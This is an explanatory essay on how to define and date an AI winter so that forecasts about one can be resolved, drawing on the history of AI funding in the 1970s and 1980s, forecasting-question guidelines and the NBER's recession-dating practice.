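# How to define and date an AI winter so that forecasts about it can be resolved

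## What an AI winter is and what makes a question about one resolvable

An AI winter is a long, broad decline in artificial intelligence progress, or in funding and interest. Popular histories count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, though historians dispute the first. People also forecast a third, and some bet money on it. A forecast needs a definition that both sides accept in advance, while a history can use a looser one because readers can dispute it afterwards.

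### The 1984 panel

Reference works trace the term to the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits the term to the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank. It also attributes to Daniel Crevier the description of a winter that most later accounts repeat, a chain reaction in which cynicism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funding bodies, until serious research stops.

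The transcript, published the following year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), supports little of this. Minsky was not on the panel, and nobody on it laid out the four-step chain. Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the session, sketched a worst case for five years ahead. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project goes nowhere, every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said that "some" already called this condition the "AI Winter". He thought both this outcome and a milder version of it were unlikely.

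Schank described a different chain of events. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book or two on the subject. He feared that those groups would disappoint and that the companies' presidents would then complain to officials near the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon spelled out the last link, that research funding would stop, but doubted it would happen. He considered four mistaken expectations a customer might hold, about what AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how often projects succeed, and how few mistakes the finished product makes. In each case, he argued, the disappointed customer would end up better informed and keep paying.

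The panelists also disagreed about how bad a downturn might get. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said the outcome could be an unbroken boom, a shakeout, a retreat to where the field had been four or five years earlier, or McDermott's catastrophe. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected at most an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks a little and becomes less fragile.

The domino story is a theory of what causes a winter, so a definition that includes it will exclude any winter with another cause. If funding collapsed because interest rates rose, while researchers stayed optimistic, a forecaster applying that definition strictly would have to answer that no winter had occurred.

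### Four things that can fall separately

The chain also conflates four quantities that have repeatedly diverged: capability progress (how fast AI systems get better at tasks), investment (what governments and companies spend), research activity (people, papers, conferences) and reputation (what investors, the press and the public think of the field).

In the 1970s, funding tightened at the few elite American laboratories that had depended on DARPA contracts, and researchers were discovering that many of their central problems were mathematically intractable. But the historian Thomas Haigh found in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. So research activity grew rapidly while capabilities progressed slowly and investment was weak, at least at the elite laboratories.

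By 1984 the imbalance had reversed. Schank told the Austin audience that a DARPA official had complained of having more money than scientists to fund, because companies were hiring researchers away to build products. Investment was rising, but Schank thought research was shrinking.

In the 1990s, AI's reputation fell while its capabilities improved. Startups could not raise money and attendance at AI conferences sank, but by the end of the decade an ordinary home computer could transcribe continuous speech (Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM). Something similar may be happening now. In November 2026, a record net 38 percent of fund managers (those who agree minus those who think the opposite) told Bank of America that companies were overinvesting in AI (Stringham 2026, *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*). *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn 2026),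 an investor's view of that month's fall in AI shares, nevertheless described capabilities as jumping upwards.

Writers who use the term today often mean only one of the four. In *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a model of boom-and-bust cycles, a winter follows a sudden collapse in demand, and investment falls too. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) instead defines a "winter regime" by technical limits. A family of AI methods is in one when at least two of three constraints bind at once: on what the methods can represent, on how much computation they need, and on how well they generalise from data. Either kind of winter could occur without the other. Investors could keep funding a method with these limits, for example. Two people who had each read one of these papers could therefore take opposite sides of a bet on "an AI winter" while agreeing about both the market and the technology.

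Any count of projects, grants or job titles that contain the words "artificial intelligence" will fall when the words go out of fashion, whatever happens to the work. In McDermott's worst case, researchers would rename their projects, and one member of the 1984 audience, from a large company, said his group was already trying to drop the term. Haigh notes that companies in the 1990s went on automating decisions with encoded rules but called the result "business logic".

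### Levels, growth rates and dates

Suppose that yearly spending on AI runs as follows, in invented figures.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 150 | 210 | 252 | 265 | 238 |
| Change on the year before | – | +50% | +40% | +20% | +5% | −10% |

The growth rate falls from year 3 onwards, but spending itself falls only in year 6, when it is still higher than in year 3. If a growth slowdown counts as a winter, one could start in year 3, when spending had just doubled in two years. Someone who requires spending to fall has to wait until year 6, and may well think a 10% dip is too small to count.

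This matters because fast growth nearly always slows. In Haigh's count, the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period that most accounts treat as a golden age. Defining a winter as a slowdown in that series would have placed one in those years.

A condition about AI capability has to concern the rate of progress. The best score that any AI system has reached on a given test almost never goes down, because the old system still exists when a new one disappoints, so a winter that required capability to fall would be close to impossible. Whoever writes the criteria therefore has to specify how much progress must slow. A condition about investment can concern either its level or its growth rate, but the writer has to specify which.

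A forecast question can also ask whether a winter occurs, when it began or when it ended. Whether one occurs depends only on some measure crossing a threshold. The start is harder to determine because the natural choice is the peak, which nobody can recognise until later figures have come in below it. The end date depends on whether a winter ends at the trough or when the measure returns to its old peak. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. That winter lasted about thirteen years by the first definition and about a quarter of a century by the second.

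### What a resolvable question needs

A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide its answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus has refined its advice on writing them over thousands of questions, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* cover most of what an AI winter question requires, which comes to five things.

1. An event, in defined terms. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless taxi company. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could arrive months apart.

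2. A threshold. Ohlander's shakeout, his retrenchment and McDermott's catastrophe differ only in degree, so a question has to draw a line somewhere among them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* offers a definition that, in its own words, "fixes vocabulary, not thresholds". That is fair enough for a theory, but no one could settle a bet with it.

3. A named data source, and a second one in case the first fails. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 of their machine-written questions, and the expert annulled three. In all three the data were missing: a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one series, and the other two questions named sources that did not publish the required figure. Those questions ran for less than three months. One about 2030 gives its source years in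 which to change its method or close.

4. A window, with exact dates. If the criteria require a fall to last two years, they also have to specify whether both years must fit inside the window or only the start of the fall.

5. A rule for disputes. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. As Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, recounts, they had to appoint an arbiter, who was unsure of the verdict even after giving it. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes the underlying choice: an author can write out the details in advance, or state the principles and a procedure for deciding details later. Either can work, provided that everyone knows beforehand which one applies.

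A simple test covers all five. Two informed people with the same records must reach the same answer. Metaculus recommends a similar test, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, under which a clairvoyant who could see the future must be able to say definitively whether the criteria had been met. The two-person test is a little stricter because it relies on written records, while a clairvoyant might also see spending that no company ever discloses.

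Now suppose the question is "Will there be an AI winter by 2030?" and it is early 2031. Spending on data centres and chips has dropped 35% from a peak in 2027, and AI shares have halved. But the best systems still improve every few months, and researchers publish more papers than ever. One of our two people answers yes because spending and share prices have fallen so far, while the other answers no because research is flourishing. They agree on all the figures, and more research wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the question doesn't specify which figures count.

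The question is also unclear in smaller ways. "By 2030" might mean before that year starts or before it ends. A slump that began in November 2029 might be a winter or just a bad quarter. The question also doesn't specify whether a fall confined to the United States would be enough, or who decides.

Metaculus gives a similar example, "Will the US decline as a world power?", and suggests breaking it into checkable pieces, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050. One such piece for an AI winter might read, "In any calendar year from 2027 to 2030, will the combined capital expenditure of five named companies, as first stated in their annual reports, be at least 30% below its highest earlier yearly value?" Our two people could answer that in a few minutes once the 2030 reports were out. With a back-up source and a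 named judge, the question would meet all five requirements.

It would also be a question about investment at five companies, and the headline "Will there be an AI winter?" would be much broader than that. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells reviewers to make sure that a headline matches the scope of the criteria beneath it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Precise criteria can therefore still give the wrong answer. They produce a false positive if they are met but informed observers later agree that there was no winter, and a false negative if a winter occurs but they are not met.

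Gil describes a false negative from another field. Traders on the exchange Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any, so the exchange settled the contract as "no". Two people with the same records would have agreed on that answer even though it was false.

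Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of missing an AI winter but raises the risk of a false alarm. A 20% fall in spending may be only an ordinary pause between two generations of chips, while a 60% threshold may exclude a slump that closes laboratories and ends careers. The right threshold depends on who will use the answer.

A bettor can live with either error if it is predictable. Anyone who had read the missile contract closely could have estimated the chance that the Pentagon would stay silent and adjusted the price they were willing to pay. Surprises hurt bettors, so an arbiter with wide discretion makes them nervous. Gil points out that such an arbiter can still be worth having when the written criteria seem likely to diverge from what people care about, if the arbiter is trustworthy and most forecasters can guess the ruling.

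A policymaker has to act on the answer, so the harm from each kind of error matters, and the two are rarely equal. *Toward a new AI winter?* suggests that governments could support basic research during downturns. Let *p* be the probability that a real winter has begun, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Funding the research is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing a winter is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the government should fund the research once the probability passes 20%, and it will want a low threshold that is met early. A regulator who planned to relax oversight of AI companies once a winter set in might find a false alarm more harmful than a missed winter, and would then want a high threshold.

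Both errors are less harmful when a historian makes them, because a historian has no deadline and can revise a verdict when better records turn up. They still do damage because other people copy the verdict. Haigh complains that the story of a 1970s winter is becoming entrenched even though it owes more to online summaries than to scholarship. If he is right, anyone who tunes a definition until it reproduces the accepted list of winters will carry that error into the next forecast.

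## What the records of the 1970s and 1980s show

Wikipedia's article on AI winters, as Haigh quotes it, lists two major ones, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. A forecaster testing a definition against the past will probably start from those dates, but the records behind them are patchy. Historians describe some of the most famous cuts without giving an amount. Where budget figures survive, they often point to a different year, or show one programme shrinking while neighbouring ones grew.

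### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

The earliest of the famous cuts, to machine translation, came before either winter. The American military had been funding the field from early on. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, harshly criticized the field's progress, and funding dried up. Haigh recounts the episode in Communications of the ACM but gives no figure for the lost funding.

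Other branches of AI were doing well. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, describes the 1960s as the start of a golden age. In 1965 the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, gave Stanford more money so that its AI laboratory could upgrade its computers and launch five large projects. In 1966 the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened an AI centre, which later built a robot called Shakey. That year could reasonably count as a winter for machine translation, but not for robotics.

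In 1973 the mathematician Sir James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic science. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI group. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he opposed funding attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The histories give no budget figures to support the usual account, which blames him for a collapse of British AI research and a loss of confidence abroad.

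The Lighthill report's influence in America is disputed. The National Research Council reports that the Pentagon convened its own panel in response, and that the two reviews led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

### American defence money in the 1970s

The usual explanation for an American winter is the Mansfield Amendment. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, out of worry about the military's power over universities, and it barred the Pentagon from funding research that had no direct military use. Haigh dates it to 1973, just before the supposed winter, but the National Research Council dates it to 19 November 1969. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the agency's AI programme of the 1980s, adds that Congress repealed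 it the following year. The Pentagon nevertheless kept the stricter policies it had adopted. Because the repeal came well before 1974, any effect the law had on AI in the supposed winter must have come through habits that outlasted it.

Accounts of the funding also differ. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, the agency cut AI funds at the start of the decade, after the field's pioneers had failed to keep their promises. The National Research Council finds that the agency's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", though officials began to demand interim reports and tangible results. Roland and Shiman describe greater pressure a few years later under George Heilmeier, who became director of the agency, by then called DARPA, in 1975. Heilmeier asked how he would know whether each project was making progress, and he thought many AI proposals were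 too unfocused to deserve support.

Separating basic from applied research makes these accounts easier to reconcile. Roland and Shiman report that at the start of the 1970s DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied work. Under Heilmeier the shares roughly reversed, while the office's total budget stagnated. With a flat budget, that reversal would have cut basic research by a third and increased applied work by half. Inflation made the real loss larger. A laboratory that wanted to study intelligence for its own sake could therefore lose a lot of funding, while one willing to build a test version of a naval command centre could gain. The shares cover all of the office's computing research, so they can't show how AI fared against other fields such as computer networks.

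Roland and Shiman's figures deserve more weight than the other two accounts. The National Research Council relied mainly on published histories and interviews, whereas Roland and Shiman saw many of DARPA's internal papers, although the agency never gave them full access. Their book also shows that federal funding for mathematics and computer science together, adjusted for inflation, did not regain its 1967 level until 1982 or 1983 (their notes give both years). That slump complicates the idea of an AI winter because it lasted about fifteen years and began well before 1974. If AI budgets shrank only as much as those of other fields, the cause was a general squeeze on research that had little to do with AI.

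Of the cuts, the one to speech recognition has the clearest figures. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and intended to continue for five more. Its advisers set a target of a 1,000-word vocabulary on a narrow subject, with few speakers and little background noise. Five years later, according to the National Research Council, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY program came close to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to run the tests. Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, while J. C. R. Licklider, who had twice headed the computing office, thought it had met its main objectives. DARPA ended the programme after the first five years.

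The argument over HARPY was much like the one two bettors would have over a badly written contract. DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984, and this time managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance.

### What the membership counts can and cannot prove

Haigh bases his case that no first winter occurred on two series that cover the field more broadly. The first is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. According to his column, SIGART had already doubled in the four years before 1973, so its growth did not slow when the supposed winter arrived. The column also shows that the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The second series is the frequency of the phrase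 "artificial intelligence" in English-language books, which rose steadily through the 1970s.

Membership measures interest rather than funding, since people can join a society and read its newsletter while their grant applications fail. Haigh accepts that researchers at a few elite laboratories may have suffered. He quotes SIGART's bulletin, which divided American AI research into a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with smaller groups, and people scattered across other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. People at the visible sites were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so he argues that their troubles shaped the memory of the whole field.

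Even the elite laboratories' losses are uncertain. The budget evidence indicates that one American agency shifted away from basic research and retreated from robotics and speech, but it doesn't establish that total spending on AI fell, in the United States or anywhere else. Without a data series on total spending, nobody can prove or disprove that there was a winter of investment in the 1970s.

The comparison with the ACM also makes AI's growth look more exceptional than it was. SIGART's membership grew by roughly 21% a year between 1969 and 1978, faster than the ACM's but at about the same rate as the supply of young computer scientists. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science that American universities awarded each year rose from 2,388 to 15,121 over nearly the same period. That is growth of about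 20% a year. The counts show that the research community was not shrinking, but they don't show whether AI was gaining on the rest of computing.

### Strategic Computing and the Lisp machine makers

The second winter followed a much larger boom and is better documented. In the early 1980s, companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of $1 billion, whose showpieces included a self-driving military vehicle. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The first two rows come from the National Research Council and the last two from Roland and Shiman.

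| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 | – | – |
| DARPA basic AI research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 | – | – |
| Strategic Computing, whole programme | – | 68.2 | 104 | 102.3 | 132 | – | under 100 |
| DARPA computing office, AI and robotics | – | – | – | 47 | – | under 31 | – |

Federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, a year after the usual start date given for the winter. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18% that year, but civilian agencies increased theirs enough to make up the difference. The federal series ends in 1988, so it can't show when the total peaked or how far it later fell.

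The histories disagree about when funding for Strategic Computing peaked. Roland and Shiman put its largest allocation in 1988. The National Research Council gives federal totals with and without the programme, and the difference is $116 million for 1986, $92 million for 1987 and $115 million for 1988. Those figures put the peak in 1986, by $1 million. A rule that dates a winter from the peak would give dates two years apart, depending on which history the arbiter consulted.

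DARPA's computing offices took a large budget cut in 1986 for reasons that had little to do with AI. A new law to reduce the federal deficit forced savings across the Pentagon, and DARPA's leaders passed much of the burden to these offices. Between January and July, their combined budget for the year fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million, or 31%, according to Roland and Shiman. Some projects closed and others slowed. Yet total federal spending on AI rose by 60% that year, and expert systems were still attracting investors. If a winter were defined as a 30% fall in DARPA's computing budget, 1986 would count as one, even though AI was booming.

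The cuts aimed at AI itself came after September 1987, when the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over the computing office. Schwartz thought that expert systems succeeded through clever programming rather than general principles, and that spending heavily on AI could not produce the missing ideas, an effort he compared to rowing to the moon. By 1989 the office's spending on AI and robotics had fallen by at least a third from its 1987 level. Schwartz abandoned the self-driving vehicle, and spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

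But Schwartz also raised the budget for speech recognition, gave more to Carnegie Mellon's own experimental vehicle and began funding research on neural networks. His superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

Strategic Computing's total allocation peaked in 1988, by Roland and Shiman's count, and the programme had spent almost exactly the planned $1 billion when it closed in June 1993. *AI Winter* overstates what happened when it lists the programme's new spending on AI as cancelled in 1988, though a growing share of the money did go to parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors. A forecast tied to the total budget would have missed the fall in AI research until at least 1989. Tying the forecast to the AI portion would have shown the fall sooner, provided that DARPA went on publishing the breakdown. It might not have, since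 Roland obtained an accounting of the programme's costs only through a freedom of information request in 1998.

The list also includes the 1987 collapse of the market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. None of these histories gives sales figures. The market collapsed partly because companies such as Sun Microsystems began to sell ordinary workstations that could do the same work for less. Software for building expert systems soon ran on the cheaper machines too. The manufacturers of Lisp machines lost money, but a customer who switched to a Sun workstation might have gone on doing just as much AI. Sales of specialised hardware can therefore fall because demand for AI has collapsed, or only because the hardware is no longer needed.

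Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then found that they had to hire other specialists to maintain them. Haigh reports that in 1989 the computer manufacturer DEC had 59 technical staff looking after the rules and infrastructure of its system for configuring customers' orders, the industry's most famous success. Few firms could afford that, but the trade survived. The National Research Council cites an estimate from the late 1990s that put the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use.

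### When the second winter ended

Haigh agrees that there was a second winter but considers it far longer than Wikipedia does, calling it a "two-decade slump." He argues that by the end of the 1980s, Drew McDermott's worst case from the 1984 panel was happening just as McDermott had described it. Events fit that scenario less closely than Haigh claims. Strategic Computing was still spending close to $100 million a year. McDermott's scenario also required every startup to fail, but several expert-system companies survived, including two that DARPA had funded.

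Haigh's main evidence for the length of the slump is again how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in books. Its frequency fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 it was less than a third of its peak and still falling. Few of the budget figures are as consistent over such a long period, but this series measures reputation. It also falls when researchers stop using the phrase, as the earlier discussion of labels showed.

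Haigh adds that nobody won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work in AI between 1995 and 2010. This is weak evidence for dating the end of the 1980s boom. By Haigh's own account, awards lag years behind the research they honour, and AI had also gone without one between 1975 and 1994, a period that includes the whole boom.

AI funding in the 1990s is hard to trace because much of it moved between programmes. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But DARPA also spread AI work across applied programmes, one of which, Intelligent Systems and Software, received roughly $60 million in 1995. By then, total federal funding for computer science had risen to almost $1 billion a year, according to the National Research Council. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea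 rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and warns that the usual history may describe only Britain and the United States.

The end of the second winter therefore varies by almost two decades depending on the measure used. Wikipedia gives 1993, the year in which expert systems were slowly reaching the bottom, according to *AI Winter*. Conference attendance reached its low around 1999, and book mentions had not begun to recover by 2010.

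Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, compared 16 published illustrations of AI's history from research papers, blogs and presentations. They found that the illustrations generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, which would start two years after Wikipedia's second winter ended.

### Why sixteen timelines all contain a winter

To compare the drawings, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen put each on a scale of "temperature" from +10 to −10. The highest point of every drawing scores +10 and the lowest −10, and the points between them receive scores according to their height:

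score = −10 + 20 × (height − lowest height) / (highest height − lowest height)

Every timeline therefore contains a −10, however mild its worst moment. A timeline that showed growth every year would score −10 in its first year. The method shows when each illustrator thought AI was at its coldest, but not whether any of them thought it was cold enough to count as a winter.

A later boom also changes the scores of earlier years. Suppose that someone draws AI's fortunes at the heights below, which are invented.

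| | 1975 | 1986 | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the drawing | 1 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Score if the drawing stops in 1995 | −10 | +10 | 0 | – |
| Score if it continues to 2023 | −10 | −5.8 | −7.9 | +10 |

The score for 1995 falls from neutral to nearly freezing between the second and third rows, although nothing about 1995 has changed. Even the boom of 1986 now looks like a winter. Anyone who scales a series by its highest value should use only the data available up to the date in question, because otherwise a boom in 2040 could make the present look like a winter.

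The sixteen illustrations record what people believed about AI's past, and their makers could have learned those beliefs from one another, so the illustrations are not independent measurements either. If many of the makers started from the same online summaries, agreement among the illustrations proves little.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen use the comparison to argue that the illustrators overlooked a boom. Around 2001 researchers began work on the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on web pages so that programs could reason about it, and on software agents that would use those labels to carry out tasks for people. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen searched Google Scholar for "software agents" and found 463 results dated 1990 to 1994 and 15,700 dated 2000 to 2004. None of the 16 illustrations mentions either subject.

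The counts are rough because, as the two researchers acknowledge, Google Scholar includes duplicates and documents that use a phrase only in passing, and it covers some disciplines and languages better than others. But a thirty-fourfold rise is too large to dismiss. Whether the rise belongs in the history of AI depends on how the Semantic Web is classified. The ACM's standard scheme places it under information systems, but Ora Lassila, one of the Semantic Web's founders, has suggested that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad name. If the Semantic Web counts as AI, then AI research was expanding quickly in the early 2000s, which weakens the case for a long winter.

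### Advances made during the supposed winters

Technical work continued through both periods. At Stanford, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN between 1972 and 1980. Defense Media Network reports that it used around 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and was right in 69% of a set of test cases. Programmers then removed its medical rules to make a general tool, which became a model for the commercial expert systems of the 1980s. In the speech programme that DARPA later cancelled, James Baker introduced a statistical word-recognition method that eventually led to successful products.

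During the second winter, the US military used a planning system called DART to move troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. A former director of DARPA reportedly thought that DART alone had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although the National Research Council cautions that changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the increase.

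Testing whether progress slowed requires a consistent score over time, because every decade has some successes to list. Speech recognition comes closest to providing such a score. The target for 1976 was 1,000 words of continuous speech. Dragon Systems, the company that Baker founded with Janet Baker, demonstrated a 5,000-word system in 1990 and sold a 23,000-word system in 1997. Vocabulary grew by about 12% a year over the first fourteen years and about 24% a year over the next seven, most of which fall inside the second winter. The tests differed in their speakers, subjects and computers, so these rates are rough. But they don't support the idea that capability progress slowed when AI's funding and reputation declined.

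### The episodes side by side

The table lists the falls described above, including the false alarm of 1986. Where it gives no amount, the histories used here describe a fall but give no figure for it.

| What fell, and where | By how much | For how long | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation funding, US, after 1966 | No amount; "dried up" | Not stated | Poor: description only |
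| Support for AI, UK, chiefly Edinburgh, after 1973 | No amount | 1974 to 1980 in the usual account | Poor: description only |
| Basic research at DARPA's computing office, US, 1970s | From about 60% of the budget to 42% | Until at least 1980 | Fair: covers all computing, not only AI |
| DARPA speech programme, US, about 1976 | From $3 million a year to nothing | About eight years, until 1984 | Good on the amount; historians dispute the reason |
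| DARPA computing budget, US, 1986 | 31% | January to July | Good, but the cause was the federal deficit |
| Lisp machine sales, mainly US, from 1987 | No amount; "collapsed" | Permanent | Poor: cheaper machines replaced them |
| AI and robotics at DARPA's computing office, US, 1987 to 1989 | At least 34% | Two years or more; partly restored for 1991 | Good, but only one office |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1988 to 1990 | At least 24% | Until it closed in 1993 | Fair: sources differ on the peak |
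| DARPA information sciences, US, 1991 to 1996 | 37% | Five years or more | Fair: AI was only part of it, and other AI work sat elsewhere |
| Mentions of AI in English-language books, from the late 1980s | More than two thirds | Two decades or more | Good as a series, but it measures reputation |

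## How economists date recessions, by committee and by rule

The ten falls in that table began in different years, and nobody has the job of deciding which of them add up to a winter. For American recessions, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation, does that job. It published its first business-cycle dates in 1929 and in 1978 created a committee of economists to maintain them. No law defines a recession, and the government publishes no dates of its own, so researchers and newspapers use the committee's. Other economists have written fixed rules that anyone can apply to published figures. Both methods have long records, including some embarrassing failures, and whoever writes a question about an AI winter will have to choose one or combine them.

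### How the committee decides

The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee therefore considers depth, diffusion (how widely the decline spreads) and duration. A downturn has to meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another.

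The committee applied that allowance to the recession of 2020. Activity peaked in February and reached its trough in April, so the decline did not last "more than a few" months. But in those two months unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% and industrial production fell by about 17%, according to Michaillat (2025), *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*. The committee decided that a fall this deep and widespread should count as a recession even if it proved brief.

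It usually consults six monthly series:

- personal income, excluding government transfers such as pensions and benefits
- the number of jobs on company and government payrolls, excluding farms
- employment as households report it
- consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales
- industrial production

The committee adjusts the money figures for inflation. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, it has given most weight to income and payroll jobs in recent decades, but it has no fixed rule for which series to include or how to weight them.

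These series rarely turn at the same time. In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for its first 46 years, called this the basic problem of dating a business cycle. The problem was acute after the 2001 recession. By mid-2003 output had risen 4.0% from its low and was 3.3% above its previous peak, but payroll employment had not begun to recover. The committee followed output and dated the trough to November 2001. A committee that gave more weight to employment could have used the same figures to date the trough at least a year and a half later.

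The NBER's committee also dates the end of a recession to the trough, even if activity is still low, rather than to the point when activity regains its old peak. The recession that began after December 2007 therefore ended in June 2009, although payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. The choice between these two end points changed the length of the second AI winter by more than a decade.

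### Waiting for the announcement

The NBER lists the date on which the committee announced each turning point since 1978.

| Turning point | Announcement | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 |
| Trough, July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| Peak, July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 |
| Trough, November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| Peak, July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 |
| Trough, March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
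| Peak, March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 |
| Trough, November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| Peak, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 |
| Trough, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| Peak, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 |
| Trough, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

On average the committee took a little over seven months to announce a peak and fifteen to announce a trough. In 1991 and 2020 the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun.

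The delay is deliberate. The committee waits for statisticians to revise the early figures and for activity to fall so far that even an immediate rebound would count as a new expansion. As a result, it has not changed a date since 1978.

A forecast question that relies on such a committee has to leave time for it to act. A question about whether a recession would begin by January 2008 could not have resolved "yes" until December 2008. If its rules had required a "no" if there was no announcement by mid-2008, it would have resolved incorrectly.

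### Judgment and its critics

Two economists with the same six series could reach different dates, because the committee publishes neither weights for the series nor a threshold for a "significant" decline. Its definition therefore fails the two-person test proposed earlier. A question about a recession can still pass that test, but only if it resolves according to the committee's announcement.

The criteria have also changed. Romer and Romer (2019), who were both on the committee at the time, trace the changes in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*. Researchers at the Bureau relied on unemployment in the early postwar decades, but the committee later dropped it. As late as 1977, the researchers still consulted some series in current dollars, which inflation can push up while real activity falls. Their predecessors set the dates up to 1927 hastily, and the Bureau has hardly revised them since. Romer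 and Romer favor giving statistical measures a larger role while keeping some judgment.

The committee defends its discretion by saying that it applies no fixed formulas, but works from the underlying concept of a recession and tries to keep the chronology consistent. Its best evidence comes from March 2020. The monthly employment surveys cover the period that contains the 12th of the month, so they missed the collapse in the second half of March. The committee normally gives little weight to new claims for unemployment insurance, but it used them that month because they showed the collapse. Fixed weights chosen in calmer years would have given the claims almost no influence.

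The committee also does not rely on the unemployment rate, because it can turn well before or after activity does. Unemployment rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% in December, while activity was still growing. After the March 1991 trough, it kept rising for 15 months.

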